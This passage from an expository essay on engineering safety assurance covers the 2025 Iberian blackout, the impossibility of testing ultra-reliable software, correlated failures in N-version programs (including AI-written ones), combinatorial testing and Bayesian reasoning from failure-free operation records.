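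After that crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not change the software. The agency reminded pilots of the existing procedure and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand, and they turned the motor back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

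### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal lost 5,900. Operators restored supply after 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

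Grid operators plan for failures with the N-1 rule. If a grid with N elements, such as lines, transformers and generators, loses any one of them, it must keep running within safe limits on the remaining N − 1. Operators check this by removing one element at a time in a computer simulation. In fault tree terms, they are looking for cut sets with one member. A grid with 1,000 elements requires 1,000 simulations, and checking every pair would require another 499,500.

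The Spanish grid seems to have met the rule. According to Digital Substation, the operators' calculations showed the grid was N-1 secure that morning. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said the events went far beyond what the rule covers, though it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The panel's simplified diagram of causes includes no breach of the rule.

The problem was how the grid controlled its voltage. An alternating-current grid carries reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Voltage rises when equipment supplies more reactive power than other equipment absorbs. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, while generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it.

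In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage swung across the network. The French and Spanish operators took the measures they had agreed for such cases, and the swings died down. But these measures also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, although it stayed within the permitted range. When the voltage was low during the swings, operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which they then had to reconnect by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was in use.

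Then the generators began to disconnect:

- At 12:32:57, a transformer disconnected and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation around Granada, along with the reactive power those generators had been absorbing. The voltage rose.
- At 12:33:16, another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz.
- At 12:33:17, 928 megawatts disconnected across several provinces.

In 20 seconds the grid had lost 2,010 megawatts, about 8% of Spanish demand. Each loss raised the voltage further, and protection systems disconnected more generators. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links with France and Morocco. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, but cutting demand is a remedy for a shortage of power and could not lower the voltage.

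ENTSO-E identified several reasons why nothing stopped the voltage rise. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators disconnected. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. The rules for conventional plants did not specify how quickly they should respond to voltage changes. Many generators also had protective settings that broke the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs.

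The grid lost far more than one element, as Red Eléctrica argued, but the later losses were largely consequences of the earlier ones. A simulation that removes one generator and assumes the rest will stay connected can show a grid as secure when it is not. To detect this kind of cascade, the simulation must also represent the voltage controls and protective settings of the other generators.

Investigators disagree about when the trouble began. Red Eléctrica judged that events before noon were neither significant nor a cause of the blackout, while the panel put the first significant voltage variations at 10:30. The panel called the day a typical spring day, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain, Portugal blackout* (2026).

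### Different mistakes need different remedies

At Aloha, the tests left out a condition, an old and badly glued joint in salt air. The analysts at Fukushima treated the generators as independent, although one flood could stop them all. Boeing made a wrong assumption about people, and the Iberian operators' rule did not account for how generators would affect one another. These kinds of error overlap, since the analysts at Fukushima also left out a condition, the flood.

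Extra equipment would have helped much more in some cases than in others. Using a second sensor would probably have prevented both MAX crashes, and Boeing later made MCAS compare both sensors. More generators in the same basements would not have helped at Fukushima, though one generator and its switchgear on a hill might have helped a great deal. For the Aloha fuselage, testing old aircraft would have provided the best additional evidence. After the accident, the FAA began to require manufacturers to show through full-scale tests that widespread cracking would not occur within an aircraft's planned life.

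### Whether anyone could have known

In the 1970s, the sociologist Barry Turner studied disasters and found that people had ignored warnings before each one. Downer argues that the Aloha accident was different because the engineers' beliefs about cracks were wrong but well founded, so they could see the warning signs without understanding them. He is also cautious about the official criticism of the airline, because American accident reports conventionally assign blame. The airline protested that it had followed the rules and that its maintenance was not unusual.

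His argument is convincing for the engineers who certified the aircraft in the 1960s, but less so for the months before the accident. In October 1987, Boeing found cracks at many rivets while testing another 737 fuselage section. The NTSB believed that compulsory inspection of all the joints might have made the accident less likely. According to the FAA, the history of corrosion and cracking was widely known by then, but people did not fully understand what it implied. The error in the original analysis may therefore have been unavoidable, but the accident twenty years later could probably have been prevented.

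Downer's claim fits the other cases less well. TEPCO had calculated the height of the wave, and Boeing had seen a pilot struggle with the fault. The claim partly fits the Iberian blackout. No cascade of this kind had blacked out part of the continental European grid before, but engineers understood each of the mechanisms, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes remedies that were already technically available.

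At Aloha, Fukushima and Boeing, someone had relevant information before the disaster, but the organisations did not adequately change the accepted analysis or the protections based on it. They needed a way to reopen a safety claim when new evidence contradicted it, which better foresight at the design stage would not have provided.

### What case reports leave out

Investigators write these reports because something failed, so the reports contain little about similar systems that did not fail. After the Aloha accident, in which a 737 lost part of its fuselage in flight, inspectors found bulging skin, popped rivets and other damage on almost every 737 in the airline's fleet. The other damaged aircraft had been flying without a similar failure, though two were too damaged to be worth repairing.

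This makes warnings look more informative in hindsight than they were at the time. Suppose that 10,000 systems are in use and four fail, all after showing a warning. If 2,000 of the systems that did not fail had shown a similar warning, only 4 of the 2,004 systems with a warning failed, or about 0.2%. A manager who ignored such a warning would almost never have seen a failure follow. Ignoring it could still be a serious mistake if a failure would kill hundreds of people and an inspection would cost little.

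Investigators also have to choose which causes to emphasise. The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the airline's failure to detect the damage as the probable cause, while Downer gives more weight to the failure of the straps. Both accounts fit the physical evidence. The Iberian panel included an expert from Red Eléctrica, although experts from unaffected operators led it. The panel did not guarantee that the data it had received were complete, and its evidence on disconnections of small solar installations came from one equipment manufacturer.

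The four cases also cannot provide a failure rate. They prove that an accepted analysis can be badly wrong, but they would look the same whether this happens to one analysis in ten or one in ten thousand. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to follow a whole group of approved systems, including those that never had an accident, and record how much each one was used.

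## What tests before service can and cannot show

Engineers can measure a failure rate, which accident reports cannot give, by running a finished system under conditions like those of real use and counting its failures. A test can also expose faults that no analyst thought of, since those faults can still make the system fail. Such testing works well for rifles and washing machines, but the failure rate required of an airliner's flight controls is so low that the test would take far too long.

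### Waiting for one failure

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission and assumed a constant failure rate. Such a system fails on average once in a billion missions, or once in 10 billion hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a tester with one unit can expect to wait

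10,000,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1.14 million years

for the first failure. Running several units side by side divides the wait by the number of units. Ten units would take about 114,000 years and 10,000 units would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli note that the cost of these systems rarely allows a test of more than ten.

One failure is also weak evidence. If a tester stops at the first failure and sets the pass mark so that a system that meets the requirement has a 5% chance of rejection, a system ten times worse than required will pass more than half the time. Waiting for three failures reduces the worse system's chance of passing to about 1%, but takes 342 years of testing with 10,000 units.

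Littlewood and Strigini found that even if the tester stops before any failure occurs, the reliability shown by the failure-free hours is several orders of magnitude below what is required.

### Why faster tests help only slow systems

An obvious remedy is to run the test faster than real life. Let P be the permitted probability of failure in a mission of t hours, and let K be the number of inputs that the system handles per hour. It handles K × t inputs in a mission, so each input may cause a failure with a probability of about P / (K × t). On average, the tester must try K × t / P inputs to see one failure. If each takes R hours to test, the expected test time is

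R × K × t / P.

R × K is the time needed to test one hour's worth of inputs. A flight-control computer handles about ten inputs a second. If each takes a tenth of a second to test, an hour's worth takes an hour, and the expected testing time is again 1.14 million years. With the same test time per input, the expected testing time falls to 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, and to 16 days for one that receives one input a month.

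The shutdown system of a power plant is slow in this sense. Suppose the plant needs it once a year, and engineers can simulate a demand in one minute. If the system fails on one demand in 10,000, they can expect to see a failure after about a week of testing, rather than after 10,000 years of plant operation. Even so, a requirement can be too strict to check this way. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the protection system of a reactor proposed for Britain had to fail no more than once in a billion demands. Simulating a billion demands at one minute each would take about 1,900 years.

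This shortcut does not work for flight controls. The aircraft determines how many inputs the controls must handle, and designers usually use the computer's full capacity, so the same computer cannot process the inputs much faster in a test. Slower systems tend to do more work on each input, which lengthens R. The tester also has to check every answer, which may take longer than producing it.

### Diminishing returns from fixing faults

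These calculations assume the system does not change, but engineers normally repair the faults that a test exposes. As the system improves, a statistical model can estimate its current reliability from the lengthening gaps between failures. Littlewood and Strigini applied such a model to a military-style command and control system, measuring the gaps in program running time.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time as a multiple of that mean |
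|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | about 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | about 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | about 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | about 70 |

Between the first row and the last, the program's reliability improved less than fourfold, while the total test time grew almost twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini have seen the same pattern repeatedly. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so engineers remove them early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

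Butler and Finelli estimated how long engineers would have to keep testing and repairing a program to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement. They used data from six programs whose failure rates had fallen steeply as programmers removed bugs. In one, the chance of failure per input dropped from 98% to less than 0.1% over six repairs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that a trend seen in unreliable programs continues at much lower failure rates, where nobody has data.

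It also assumes that every repair works. A repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixed, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident that it has not, except by running the program for a long time afterwards.

### Programs that fail together

If nobody can test one program for long enough, engineers might test three programs to a modest standard and let them vote. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each of three versions fails on one input in a million. The vote goes wrong only if at least two fail on the same input. If they fail independently, the chance of this is about three in a trillion per input, or roughly one in 100 million over an hour at one input per second. Without independence, the hourly chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

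*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a direct test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and determines whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all used the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

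Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But on 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post about the experiment on the blog The Shape of Code. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence with 99% confidence, and the difference was far larger than that test required. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

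The students had made the same mistakes separately. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. At least two students remembered only one of the two ways an angle can show that three points lie on a line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which earlier use had improved. Every common fault in their preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so the mistakes did not come from a shared classroom.

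The experiment used one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that the critics had misdescribed their work. They said they had claimed only that voting might be less reliable than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities suggests, not that it was useless.

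In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI systems. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting still reduced failures from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure.

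A larger study also found a real but limited benefit. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used twelve language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share fell below 30%.

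Experiments like these can show that versions do not fail independently, but Butler and Finelli point out that no such experiment can confirm independence at the level an airliner needs. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no double failure. An engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would estimate about one double failure in 10 billion hours, a thousand times below the true rate.

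### How many conditions have to coincide

Testers who cannot wait for failures to occur at random can search for them deliberately. Thirty conditions that can each be present or absent form more than a billion combinations, but most of these may not need their own test. If every failure depends on only a few conditions, it is enough to test every combination of present and absent conditions within each small group.

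Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), counted the conditions that had to coincide to trigger recorded software failures. A microwave oven that fails only when someone sets it to high power *and* to 20 minutes has a count of two. They collected results from several kinds of software:

- In 15 years of US recalls of medical devices, tests of every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the faults that the researchers could analyse. The most complicated failure needed four conditions.
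- In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.
- They added 329 error reports from a large scientific data system that NASA was developing, and again found no failure that needed more than six.

Later work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn worked, extended the count to thousands of failure reports. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, all or nearly all of the failures involved at most six variables.

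Testing combinations of only a few inputs at a time greatly reduces the number of tests. A device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, has 10²⁰ possible combinations of all its inputs, but only 48,450,000 combinations of four. Each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 4,845 of these four-input combinations at once. If no tests overlapped, 10,000 would cover them all. Some overlap is unavoidable, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would be enough, which a computer can easily generate. In several studies cited in NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, tests of all combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found, though NIST does not promise that they always will.

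These findings are the best available answer to the worry about unlimited combinations, at least for software. They are weaker evidence about the very rare failures that matter in an airliner or a reactor. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions each failure required, and investigators may have found the complicated failures hardest to explain. A failure that needs ten conditions will also seldom happen, so few will be on record even if many such faults exist.

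The order and timing of events can matter as well as their combination. In Leveson's example of a chemical reactor, the danger arose because an alarm sounded after the catalyst went in and before the cooling water started. A test of every pair of settings could include both the alarm and the catalyst and still miss that sequence. Kuhn and colleagues accept that their approach may work less well for software of this kind. They also note that most real inputs can take far more than ten values. Testers therefore divide the values into ranges and try one from each, assuming that the program handles all values in a range alike.

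Tests can miss even a failure with a single trigger if nobody tries the value that causes it. Kuhn and colleagues mention two such failures. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed when its horizontal velocity exceeded any that Ariane 4 had reached, and a zero in one database field brought down the network of the warship USS Yorktown and disabled the ship.

### Birds and fuselages

Every result so far depends on how well the test resembles service. Downer's problem of relevance arises even when the test uses the real machine, as two physical tests from aviation show.

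Before regulators approve a jet engine, its maker fires dead birds from a compressed-air gun into the engine while it is running. The engine may stop after taking in one large bird, provided it does so without endangering the aircraft, but it must keep producing most of its thrust after taking in several smaller ones. Although the test uses a real engine and real birds, someone still has to choose the birds' weight, number and speed, where they strike, and how fast the engine turns, and each choice depends on a belief about what makes a bird dangerous to an engine.

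In January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 struck a flock of Canada geese after taking off from New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust, and the pilots landed on the Hudson River, where everyone survived. The engines had passed their bird tests, but the geese weighed about 8 pounds each, more than any bird those tests required. US investigators also questioned the rule that the test with several birds be run at full take-off speed. That may not be the most severe condition, because when the fan at the front turns more slowly, more of a bird can pass into the core of the engine, where it does more damage.

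A test that looked severe was similarly misleading for the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, which entered service in 1952. In a fatigue test that ended in 1953, a section of fuselage withstood about 18,000 cycles of cabin pressure. Yet in early 1954, two Comets broke up in flight after about 1,290 and 900 flights.

De Havilland had earlier pumped that section up to twice the normal pressure to demonstrate the strength of the cabin. The high pressure permanently stretched the metal at the corners of the windows, where the stress was greatest. When the pressure fell, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched parts. In the fatigue test that followed, each normal cycle therefore pulled on the corners less than it would have in an ordinary Comet, so cracks took longer to form and the section lasted longer than the aircraft it represented.

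British investigators put a complete Comet from service into a water tank and repeatedly pressurised its cabin, which failed after about 3,000 flights, counting both real and simulated ones. This test exposed the weakness that earlier testing had missed, but engineers knew which difference between test and service to remove only after two aircraft had crashed. Boeing's fuselage test before the Aloha accident also failed to fully reproduce service conditions.

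Engineers are often aware of such doubts. Downer cites the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who found that testers of US ballistic missiles privately doubted how well the results predicted performance in war. They knew how many assumptions the tests contained.

### Simulators and the right answers

Butler and Finelli wrote when computer time was expensive. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought that faster and cheaper computers had made very long software tests feasible, because engineers could run the program on a simulation of its computer. This weakens the objection that testing takes too long, but it makes the result also depend on the test harness, which supplies the inputs and simulates the surroundings, and on the oracle, which checks whether each output is right.

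A test setup can leave out something that matters, and repeating the tests does not fix the omission. Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX, for example, left out the alarms that accompany a faulty sensor.

Engineers can estimate how much such a doubt adds to the probability of failure in the same way as they would for doubt about a safety argument. Suppose a shutdown system passes a billion simulated demands, and its engineers put the chance that the simulator omits an important condition at 1%. If the simulator does omit one, they think the real system might fail on one demand in 10,000. That possibility adds 1% of one in 10,000, or one in a million, to the probability of failure on each demand. Another billion simulated demands would not reduce this addition, but comparing the simulator with a real plant might.

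A billion outputs are too many for people to check, so another program, called the oracle, has to check them. Knight and Leveson used their trusted 28th version, which had already been through several million tests, though they acknowledged that all 28 programs could in theory share a fault. Their experiment also revealed a flaw in a cheaper method some engineers had proposed, which was to write two versions and accept any output on which both agreed. Separate programmers make some of the same mistakes, so this method can accept a wrong answer that both versions give.

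Engineers disagree about what to do when no feasible test could show that a system meets its reliability requirement. Butler and Finelli saw only two options, to accept a less demanding requirement or to give up on measuring reliability by experiment, and they liked neither. Some practitioners have since used such arguments to defend approving software on the basis of good development practice, without a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice does not guarantee an extremely reliable product, and that there is little hard evidence of how much it helps. They would rather state how much confidence the evidence supports, even if that is embarrassingly low.

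Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea, which others have attributed to them, that testing has one fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. For the same money, testers can learn much more about a nuclear protection system, which can in principle consist of a few lines of code, than about air traffic control, which needs a vast network of programs. They therefore recommend that designers consider testing and proof from the start, and favour designs that make good evidence easier to collect.

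## How much confidence failure-free operation supports

Once a system enters service, it accumulates more hours of use than testers could practically run. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, for instance, flies more than three million hours a year. The best possible record is one with no failures, and we can calculate how low a failure rate that record supports.

### Three divided by the time

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

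e^(−λt),

where e is about 2.718. When λ × t equals 3, this probability is about 0.05. A system with a failure rate above 3/t would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of running for t hours without a failure. Statisticians call 3/t the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the bound is 0.003 per hour, or one failure in about 333 hours. The true rate may be much lower, but the record alone is not enough to establish that. Lowering the bound to one in a billion per hour would take three billion failure-free hours. The fleet of 1,000 airliners would need about 900 years to fly that long.

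The same rule applies to demands. If a shutdown system responds correctly to 3,000 demands in a row, the 95% upper bound on its probability of failure is about one in 1,000. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 4,600 demands, while lowering the bound to one in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000.

### The chance of another safe period

A passenger cares more about whether the system will fail on the next flight than about a bound on its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini calculated the probability that a system with t₀ hours of failure-free operation will run for another t hours without failing. They used a Bayesian method, which requires a prior, and gave every failure rate equal weight to represent an observer who knows nothing about the system.

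The safe record reduces the weight of each rate λ in proportion to e^(−λt₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have survived so far. Added up over all possible rates, the remaining weights come to 1/t₀. Surviving another t hours would reduce the total to 1/(t₀ + t). Dividing the later total by the earlier one gives the chance of surviving those hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the chance of survival is one half. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer should give even odds that the system will survive another 1,000. The chance of surviving another 9,000 is only 10%, and the observer can be 99% confident of survival only for about the next ten hours. Even odds of surviving another billion hours require a billion failure-free hours first. The same prior also gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, so the Bayesian and classical answers agree here.

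Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is "rather unrealistic", since engineers usually know something about a system before they run it. They therefore worked out what an observer would have to believe before a test to reach a given conclusion after it. Suppose that, after a 1,000-hour test with no failures, an observer gives the system an even chance of surviving another million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already have put that chance at 46% before the test, so almost all of the confidence came from the prior.

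### What the arithmetic assumes

Both results assume a constant failure rate. A relay's failure rate rises as it wears out, so a failure-free first year is weak evidence about its twentieth. Software updates can also change the failure rate.

The results also assume that what happens in one hour does not change the chance of failure in the next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated that each further safe decision by the software increases the confidence that the record guarantees, provided the assessor is certain that outcomes are independent. If the assessor has some doubt, the guaranteed confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. A very long safe run might only mean that the software has stayed in easy conditions, where even a poor system seldom fails.

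The recorded conditions must also be representative of future conditions. If all five demands on a plant's shutdown system came from slow rises in temperature, they provide little evidence of how it would respond to a burst pipe.

Finally, the 3/t limit holds only if someone notices every failure. If staff notice only half of them, a clean log of t hours supports an upper limit of 3/t on the rate of noticed failures, but the rate of all failures could be as high as 6/t. If nobody would notice a certain kind of failure, a clean log provides no evidence about how often it happens.

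### Adding a record to an analysis

Most critical systems undergo a safety analysis before entering service, so the assessor starts with some evidence of their safety. If, as with the newly certified airliner, the assessor has 90% confidence in the analysis, and the risk per mission is one in 100 if the analysis is wrong and, for simplicity, zero if it is right, the expected risk on the first mission is one in 1,000.

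Now suppose the system completes 1,000 safe missions. A system with a risk of one in 100 would do this with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000043, while a system with no risk would certainly do it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the chance that it would have produced the record. The probability that the analysis is wrong becomes

(0.1 × 0.000043) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.000043) ≈ 0.000005.

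The doubt has fallen from one in 10 to about one in 200,000, and the expected risk on the next mission is about one in 20 million.

However, the result depends heavily on the assumed risk of one in 100. If the risk under a wrong analysis is one in 1,000 instead, such a system has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 safe missions. The probability that the analysis is wrong is then

(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.039,

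and the expected risk on the next mission is 0.039 × 0.001, or about 4 in 100,000. This is about 800 times higher than before, although the record and the initial confidence are the same.

After 1,000 safe missions, the least favourable failure probability the assessor could have assumed is roughly one in 1,000 per mission. A much more dangerous system would probably have failed already, and a much safer one would add little to the expected risk. After 10,000 safe missions, the least favourable value is about one in 10,000. The expected risk therefore falls only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of safe missions.

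| Safe missions so far | Expected risk if a wrong analysis means 1 in 100 | Expected risk in the least favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 4 in 10,000 | about 4 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 20 million | about 4 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | practically zero | about 4 in 1 million |

Salako and Muhammad argue that an assessor can fairly choose the least favourable value after seeing the record, even though nobody's actual beliefs would change to suit the record in this way. The assessor need not believe in that value. It is enough that someone could have believed in it beforehand without contradicting anything the assessor was willing to assert. If the assessor has no evidence against that value, a favourable conclusion that depends on excluding it is not justified.

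### Conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support. A mathematician finds the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs, and the assessor then updates that prior using the system's service record.

One reason for developing it was a dispute over the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The system was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that one in 1,000 would be enough for the plant as a whole, and the regulators accepted the weaker figure. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall that some of the reasoning seemed to be that because the experts were fairly confident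 of one in 10,000, they could safely treat one in 1,000 as if it were certain. Bishop and colleagues wanted to know whether such reasoning is ever justified.

In their example, an assessor is 99% confident that a system's probability of failure on demand is at most 0.0005, and will say nothing more. Before any use, the least favourable prior puts that 99% on exactly 0.0005 and the other 1% on a system that *always* fails. The expected probability of failure is

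0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495,

or about 21 times the claimed limit. On this basis, an assessor who wanted to treat one in 1,000 as certain would need 99.91% confidence in one in 10,000. The Sizewell reasoning therefore demands far more than fair confidence if there is no record of use.

Even a short record of safe operation helps a great deal. One safe demand rules out a system that always fails, and more make other very unreliable systems unlikely. After 50 safe demands, the worst-case expected probability of failure in the example is 0.000573, only slightly above the claimed limit. This result relies on the assessor's initial 99% confidence, because 50 safe demands alone would support a bound of only about 6%.

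When initial confidence is lower, the worst-case expected probability of an accident falls more slowly with accident-free operation. In their paper on inevitable doubt, Bishop and colleagues start with 80% confidence that the probability of an accident is at most one in 100,000 per demand. The worst-case expected probability falls to one in 10,000 only after 1,000 accident-free demands.

This method never gives an expected probability below the limit the assessor first claimed, however long the record. The assessor said nothing about lower values, so the least favourable prior gives them no weight. Bishop and colleagues accept that most experts would find this too pessimistic after a very long safe record. The expected probability can fall below the limit if the assessor gives some probability, however small, to the system having no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues think an expert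 could defend such a probability for a very simple design more easily than they could defend an exact probability that a complex design has an extremely low failure rate.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use the method to work out how much safe use an assessor needs to reach a given confidence in a limit on the failure rate. In one example, the assessor is 90% confident that a self-driving vehicle for restricted sites, such as farms or factories, meets a design goal of at most one failure in 10,000 miles. The assessor wants 95% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000 miles.

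The assessor's confidence, expressed as odds, must rise from 9:1 to 19:1, slightly more than double. In the least favourable case, a vehicle that meets the goal only just meets it, and one that misses it fails just over once in 1,000 miles. These two vehicles are hard to tell apart, so each safe mile raises the odds by only about 0.09%, and the required rise takes about 830 safe miles. The classical rule, which ignores the assessor's initial confidence, requires about 3,000.

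A weak prior increases the distance required. If the assessor is only 10% confident that the vehicle meets the goal, the same formula requires about 5,700 safe miles. Showing that driverless cars are at least as safe as human drivers on public roads takes 275 million miles without a death, but only 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that they are a hundred times safer.

Zhao and colleagues warn that no single prior is the least favourable for every purpose. A prior that gives the most pessimistic expected failure rate may give a dangerously optimistic estimate of the chance that the rate is below a certain limit. Assessors therefore need to repeat the analysis for each new question.

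The method also cannot show where the initial 90% or 99% should come from. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use. Littlewood and Strigini show how much history this would take. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at

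(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Eight successful projects justify 90% confidence that a new one will succeed, and 99% confidence requires 98 successes. Both figures hold only if the new project resembles the earlier ones and a long service record has shown that each earlier one succeeded.

### Extending use in stages

An operator can also stage the release, starting with a few copies of a system and adding more only when the record supports it. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives a way to calculate how far each stage can go.

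The decision maker first chooses how confident to be that the next stage will pass without a mishap, meaning an accident or other event the operator wants to avoid. An assessor then estimates the probability that the system has no dangerous fault, or that its risk is so low it hardly matters during the trial. These two numbers determine a factor k. If the system has run for a given time without a mishap, it can run for k times as long again with the chosen confidence.

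In their example, a company is testing driverless vehicles and wants 90% confidence that each stage will pass without a mishap. The assessor is 80% confident that the vehicles have at most one accident in 100 million kilometres. Each vehicle drives 10,000 kilometres a month, so at that accident rate even 100 vehicle-months would carry only a 1% risk of an accident, which the calculation can ignore. The factor k is then 3, and the trial proceeds as follows.

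| Month | Vehicles in use | Total safe vehicle-months by the end | Further vehicle-months permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the company stops adding vehicles after the third month, the permitted 39 vehicle-months will last its nine vehicles about 4.3 months. Each safe month after that extends the limit again.

The factor of 3 comes from another worst case. Suppose that a faulty design would have a 61% chance of surviving the period already completed. It would then have a 0.61⁴, or about 14%, chance of surviving both that period and three more of the same length. Since the assessor is 80% confident that the design is not faulty, the chance of surviving the period already completed was

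0.8 + 0.2 × 0.61 = 0.922,

and the chance of surviving all four periods was

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.828.

Given that the vehicles survived the first period, their chance of surviving the next three is 0.828 / 0.922, or about 90%. This is the worst case, because any figure other than 61% would give a higher chance.

A growing fleet uses up the permitted operation sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of the time. With k equal to 3, the total may grow to four times its present value, which it reaches when the fleet has been operating for twice as long as it has now. One safe year therefore supports one more year, instead of the three it would support for a fleet of constant size. In another example, with k equal to 5, a company quadruples production after five years. The period for which it can be confident drops from 7.2 years to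 4.5 and takes about three years to recover.

A large k requires strong confidence from the start. To be 95% confident about a future period 100 times as long as the record, an assessor must already be about 95% confident that the system has no dangerous fault. Even with staged deployment, a 20% chance of a dangerous fault may still mean close to a 20% chance of an eventual mishap, but a company that starts small may discover the fault while few vehicles are exposed to it.

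The method suits simple vehicles in controlled places, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, much better than cars on public roads. Bishop and colleagues doubt that complex software for public roads has a substantial chance of being fault-free. The assessor therefore has to rely on a low but non-zero risk, which matters more as the fleet drives further. A single test vehicle cannot sample every region where the fleet will operate, and driving in summer is weak evidence about winter. The calculation also assumes that the vehicle stays unchanged, or that separate evidence shows any change did not make it less safe.

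One mishap reduces the calculated confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, because an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be a strong warning about a vehicle that should have fewer than one per 100 million kilometres. Later, reducing confidence to zero is too severe, since even an acceptably safe fleet will have an accident if it drives far enough.

### Details missing from the log

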